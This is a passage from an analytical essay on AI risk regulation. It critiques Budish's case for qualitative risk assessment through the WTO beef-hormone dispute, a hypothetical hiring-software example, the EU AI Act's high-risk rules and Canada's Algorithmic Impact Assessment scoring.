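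His diagnosis was right but incomplete, because teaching officials doesn't give them a veto. The study is small and leans towards large cities that the researchers reached through personal contacts. It covers officials who buy AI, so it is more relevant to his 2020 remark than to the ITU paper, which he helped write for people who regulate other organisations.

Even so, the ITU paper's long list of tools has no entry on how governments buy AI. One of its suggestions also looks doubtful in light of the city study. Gasser and colleagues wanted to give technical experts posts outside the normal bureaucracy so that they could have influence without first learning how it worked. In the cities, reviewers had the most control where the bureaucracy sent every purchase through them. An expert who reports directly to the head of an agency, as proposed, might still have enough authority, but only if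 someone tells that expert what the agency is buying.

Zittrain told the evaluators in 2021 that much of the Center's work had made a difference through concrete matters such as municipal procurement, because "that’s where the action is". He said officials made many policy decisions there that might not feel like policy decisions.

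## 2021: Budish's argument about measuring AI risk

Budish stated his own views most fully in *AI's Risky Business*, published after he had left the Center. He argues that governments have adopted the language of risk without settling how to measure it. He thinks they should judge AI's risks partly through discussion among the people affected, because calculation alone would miss much of what matters.

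The article still drew on Budish's time at the Center. He credits Gasser with the "initial spark", thanks Bavitz, Adam Nagy and Jessica Fjeld for feedback, and calls Nicole West Bassoff's early research critical to the article. He last consulted his online sources between November 2018 and June 2021, so he probably did much of the reading while he still worked there.

### AI principles and the missing measure

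Fjeld was lead author of the Center's survey of AI principles, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of principles every other day and wanted "some kind of yardstick" to compare them, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Her team compared 35 prominent sets and found eight common themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, human control, professional responsibility, and human values.

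Budish went back to the same 35 documents, added a few newer ones, and found that nearly a third made risk central to their approach. He doesn't list the ones he counted or say how many he added, so readers can't check the fraction. He concludes that none of them adequately explains how to define and measure risk under uncertainty. The Toronto Declaration, a statement on machine learning by human rights groups, uses the word "risk" 28 times in 16 pages but does little more than urge governments and companies to identify and reduce risks to human rights.

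He thought three official texts did better, though each left a gap.

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 banned a few practices, put heavy duties on high-risk systems, set transparency rules for some others, such as chatbots, and added no duties for the rest. The draft listed high-risk uses in eight areas, including hiring and education. The Commission could add a use in one of those areas if its risk was "equivalent to or greater than" the risk of uses already on the list. In making that comparison, the Commission had to consider factors such as how many people the system might harm and whether the harm was reversible. Budish objected that the draft gave no common measure for these factors, which left the comparison to the Commission's judgement.

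The OECD published a six-step process alongside its 2019 principles. An organisation sets out what its system is for, identifies the people involved or affected, assesses the benefits and risks for them, chooses measures to reduce the risks, carries them out, and monitors the results. The measures should be "commensurate with" the risk, a standard that is hard to apply without a way to measure the risk. Budish also criticised the OECD's report on its expert group's discussions, because it tells developers to identify everyone affected but gives those people no way to take part. He had been a member of that group, which the article doesn't mention.

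Canada's federal government sorts its automated decision systems into four levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level II decisions have moderate effects that are "likely reversible and short-term", while Level III decisions have serious, continuing effects that can be difficult to reverse. Budish objected that the directive left much unexplained about how officials should tell the two apart. He overlooked a partial answer in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that officials fill in to find the level. *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) recounts that Canada has required the assessment since April 2019.

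### Two ways to measure a risk

Regulators usually separate risk assessment, which is working out what could happen and how serious it would be, from risk management, which is deciding what to do about it. Under what Budish describes as the quantified approach, scientists assess risks by calculation and politicians then decide how to manage them. This assumes that science can measure nearly every risk and that the measurements can be kept free of politics.

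Budish rejects both assumptions. New technologies change faster than the methods for testing them, spread into many uses, and affect some groups and places more than others, so a single estimate is unreliable. Deciding what to measure is also a choice about values. An American estimate of the damage from climate change depends heavily on whether it includes harm to people in other countries. An analyst also can't calculate whether a society should care more about cancer cases or lost working days, an example Budish takes from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council.

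The choice of approach therefore affects who gets a say. A regulator that accepts only quantified risks will rely on scientists and engineers, and will tend to overlook harms that lack good data. The qualitative approach keeps the scientific evidence, adds other kinds of evidence and the views of affected people, and provides a structured process for debating them all. Budish wants AI regulators to use it because he thinks AI's greatest risks are "inherently human risks and not technical ones", such as unfairness or giving too much weight to an automated decision. He gives little support for this claim, which fits software that screens job applicants better than software that brakes a car.

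Budish also wants regulators to use numbers, so his disagreement with the other side is narrower than his labels suggest. They disagree about whether value judgements should be part of risk assessment or come only after it.

### The dispute over hormone-treated beef

His main example is a trade case from the 1990s. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires a country to base such a measure on a risk assessment.

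A WTO panel ruled against the EU in 1997. It held that risk assessment is a scientific examination of facts and that social value judgements belong to risk management. It also found no evidence that EU institutions had considered the relevant studies when they adopted the ban. Budish treats the panel's reasoning as a model of the quantified approach.

The EU appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body rejected much of that reasoning in 1998. It pointed out that the agreement never mentions risk management, so the panel's division had no basis in the text. The agreement also doesn't require a country to show a minimum level of risk. The relevant risk includes risk "in human societies as they actually exist", so assessors may consider things that laboratories can't fully measure, such as farmers misusing the hormones and inspectors failing to notice.

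Budish sees this as support for a broader idea of risk. The EU still lost, because the WTO appeal judges affirmed the panel's ultimate conclusion that the EU had not based its ban on a risk assessment. An EU statement on the University of Reading's website nevertheless called the ruling "a victory for the European consumers". Budish also writes at one point that the appeal "vacated" the panel's decision, although he later acknowledges that the appeal judges, too, found the ban improper.

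The problem was that most of the EU's own studies had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly, and the EU had never assessed the danger of misuse. One scientist did estimate that treated meat would give breast cancer to one woman in a million. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cases across the EU, but gave the estimate little weight because it didn't come from research on hormone residues in meat.

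The case is good evidence for Budish's point that some real risks are hard to quantify, but weaker evidence that assessing risk is itself political. The danger that careless farming poses to health is a matter of fact, even if nobody can measure it precisely, and the judges did not tell assessors to weigh fairness or culture. Budish concedes in a footnote that the judges were interpreting one treaty, not defining risk in general.

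### Precaution and lessons from other sciences

Some writers, including the AI governance scholar Maciej Kuziemski in 2018, had already proposed a simpler answer to uncertainty, the precautionary principle. It broadly says that governments may act against a possible danger before the science is complete. Budish replies that the principle has no agreed version. Some versions would stop an activity whatever the cost, others would ban it by default but let a company overturn the ban, and the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

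He also classes several versions with the quantified approach because they describe uncertainty as a lack of scientific evidence. That seems strained, since those versions let officials act when the numbers are missing. He argues more convincingly that officials can use the principle to decide how to respond to an uncertain danger, but must still decide which possible harms count as dangers.

Budish looked for alternatives in fields that had faced the problem earlier. In 2008 Gary Marchant and two colleagues wrote that there were no accepted methods for testing the risks of nanotechnology, and that the word covered too many products for one assessment. Budish thought the passage would be equally true of artificial intelligence. In Denmark, a panel of ordinary citizens questioned and debated with a panel of experts at "consensus conferences". The Netherlands involved a range of interested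 groups in the development of new technologies from an early stage.

These examples show that such processes can exist, but Budish gives no evidence that they led to better decisions than expert assessment would have. The same is true of his technology industry example, the Global Network Initiative, in which companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook agree to be audited on whether they follow principles on privacy and free expression. He calls it a success, citing the organisation's own account.

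### The pull towards numbers

Budish expected the quantified approach to prevail by default because a single risk score would seem to avoid the difficulty of defining words like "fair". A programmer has to turn such a word into exact instructions, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had collected 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, which Budish describes as mutually exclusive. Law, ethics and human rights offered little help in choosing among them. Of the more than 160 sets of AI principles in an inventory by the German organisation AlgorithmWatch, only Canada's directive was enforceable.

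He thought corporate habits would push in the same direction. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd had interviewed 17 people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies. One interviewee described turning the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for screening out problematic business customers. The researchers warned that checklists could give companies an "illusion of completion", the sense that ticking every box meant they had finished with ethics.

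This explains why companies might want numbers better than it explains why regulators might. Most of the frameworks Budish surveyed contained no calculations, so in his warning he was predicting how officials would fill that gap.

### A hiring system under both approaches

A made-up example shows how the approaches can differ. Suppose 2,000 qualified people apply to a large company each year, and 400 of them have taken a career break to raise children or recover from an illness. The company wants software to do the first reading of applications instead of its recruiters, and a trial gives these results.

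| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | Recruiters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| No career break (1,600 people) | 128 | 50 |
| Career break (400 people) | 32 | 50 |
| All 2,000 | 160 | 100 |

An analyst using the quantified approach might define the harm as wrongly rejecting a qualified person and put the average cost at $3,000 in lost earnings. The software would reduce the yearly harm from $480,000 to $300,000, so it would look safer.

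Under the qualitative approach, the company would talk to applicants, recruiters, engineers and groups representing parents and patients before deciding what to measure. Someone who had struggled to return to work might ask about career breaks, which the analyst had no reason to examine. The software turns out to reject 12.5% of qualified applicants who have taken career breaks, while the recruiters reject 8%. No calculation can settle whether 78 fewer mistakes in the larger group justify 18 more in the smaller one. The discussion might also bring up harms that the trial didn't measure, such as several employers buying the same software and all rejecting the same person.

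A defender of the quantified approach could fairly reply that the career-break figures are also quantitative. The analyst learned where to look from the discussion, then used statistics to confirm the problem. This supports the mixture Budish recommends, but it also means his qualitative approach would need a good deal of measurement to work.

### Objections and Budish's replies

Budish admits that his approach would make rules less predictable. A company could spend years on a hiring system without knowing whether officials would call it high-risk. He answers that certainty about a fast-changing technology is an illusion anyway, and that large technology companies have already worked under abstract human rights principles. His answer does little to help a small company that can't afford a team to follow the discussions.

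Risk assessments would also be harder to compare, since French and Japanese panels could examine the same hiring system in good faith and disagree about its risk. Budish borrows an argument from the Harvard law professor Charles Nesson about Agent Orange, a dioxin-containing herbicide that American soldiers were exposed to in Vietnam. A court had refused to admit some veterans' evidence because no scientific proof connected the chemical to their illnesses. Nesson argued in 1986 that juries could acceptably reach different verdicts on such uncertain evidence, as long as the results seemed just. He also warned that demanding statistical proof would protect companies that carelessly exposed people to toxins.

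That is a good reason not to treat missing proof as proof of safety. But it applies imperfectly to regulation, because a jury decides a dispute about something that has already happened, while a developer needs to know the rules before building anything.

Budish is least convincing on political pressure. He acknowledges that a government could invoke social values to disguise protection for its own industries, a suspicion also raised about the beef ban. He says supporters of the qualitative approach accept such drawbacks, and that experience elsewhere suggests the difficulties are "surmountable". But he proposes no specific safeguard against officials acting in bad faith. The beef appeal offers a better answer. Regulators could consider a wide range of evidence, provided they also had to produce an assessment that reasonably supported their decision.

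Budish quotes another strong objection in a footnote but doesn't answer it. The OECD argued in a 2010 report that even subjective probabilities are useful because they are explicit, so outsiders can challenge them and officials can revise them as they learn more.

### High risk in the EU and Canada by 2026

The adopted AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*. The quantified approach uses the same formula, but classifying a system under the Act requires no calculation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's third annex.

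A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no "significant risk of harm", for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant". The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, which includes predicting their performance at work. The company in the example could therefore learn from the Act that its software was high-risk, without a risk model or a citizens' panel.

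Budish tends to treat certainty and quantification as inseparable. The Act shows that a law can provide certainty without quantification, because legislators can make a political judgement about hiring software once and write it down as a clear rule. The drawback is that the Act's list may become outdated.

The exemption is further from what he wanted. The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system. Article 6 gives job applicants no part in that decision. The Commission must remove one of the conditions for the exemption if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that doing so is necessary to protect people. If the evidence is unclear, the condition stays, much like the problem Nesson saw in the Agent Orange case.

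These rules have not yet been tested in practice, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them until December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Omnibus left the Act's risk-based approach intact.

Later writers have extended the case against relying on numbers. AEI's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* argues that risk management built on engineering precision probably works for older, rule-based AI but suits generative models poorly. This objection is about the technology itself, while Budish's was mostly about its social effects. Kolt (2024) warns that systems talking to millions of people could subtly manipulate a society's values. Regulators have no obvious unit for measuring that.

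Canada, by contrast, assigns points to social judgements. The current version of its questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A system scoring above 50% is at Level III or IV, where a human must make the final decision. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can see how officials reached a rating and dispute it, which is the advantage the OECD claimed for explicit numbers. The government has also extended the directive to internal services such as hiring, according to its *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

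The scoring also supports Budish's claim that value judgements enter at the assessment stage. Questions about a system's data can add up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 available for its impact on people, and somebody at the Treasury Board had to choose those weights. If a department earns at least 80% of the 75 points for reducing risk, its risk score is cut by 15%. A system with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 75 points, so a department could score nothing for it and still get the reduction.

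Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department can therefore get a lower rating by knowing less about its own system, which is the kind of mistake Budish feared from a regulator that counts only what it can measure. The Treasury Board could correct this while keeping numerical scores by giving unknown answers the highest score until the department finds the answer.
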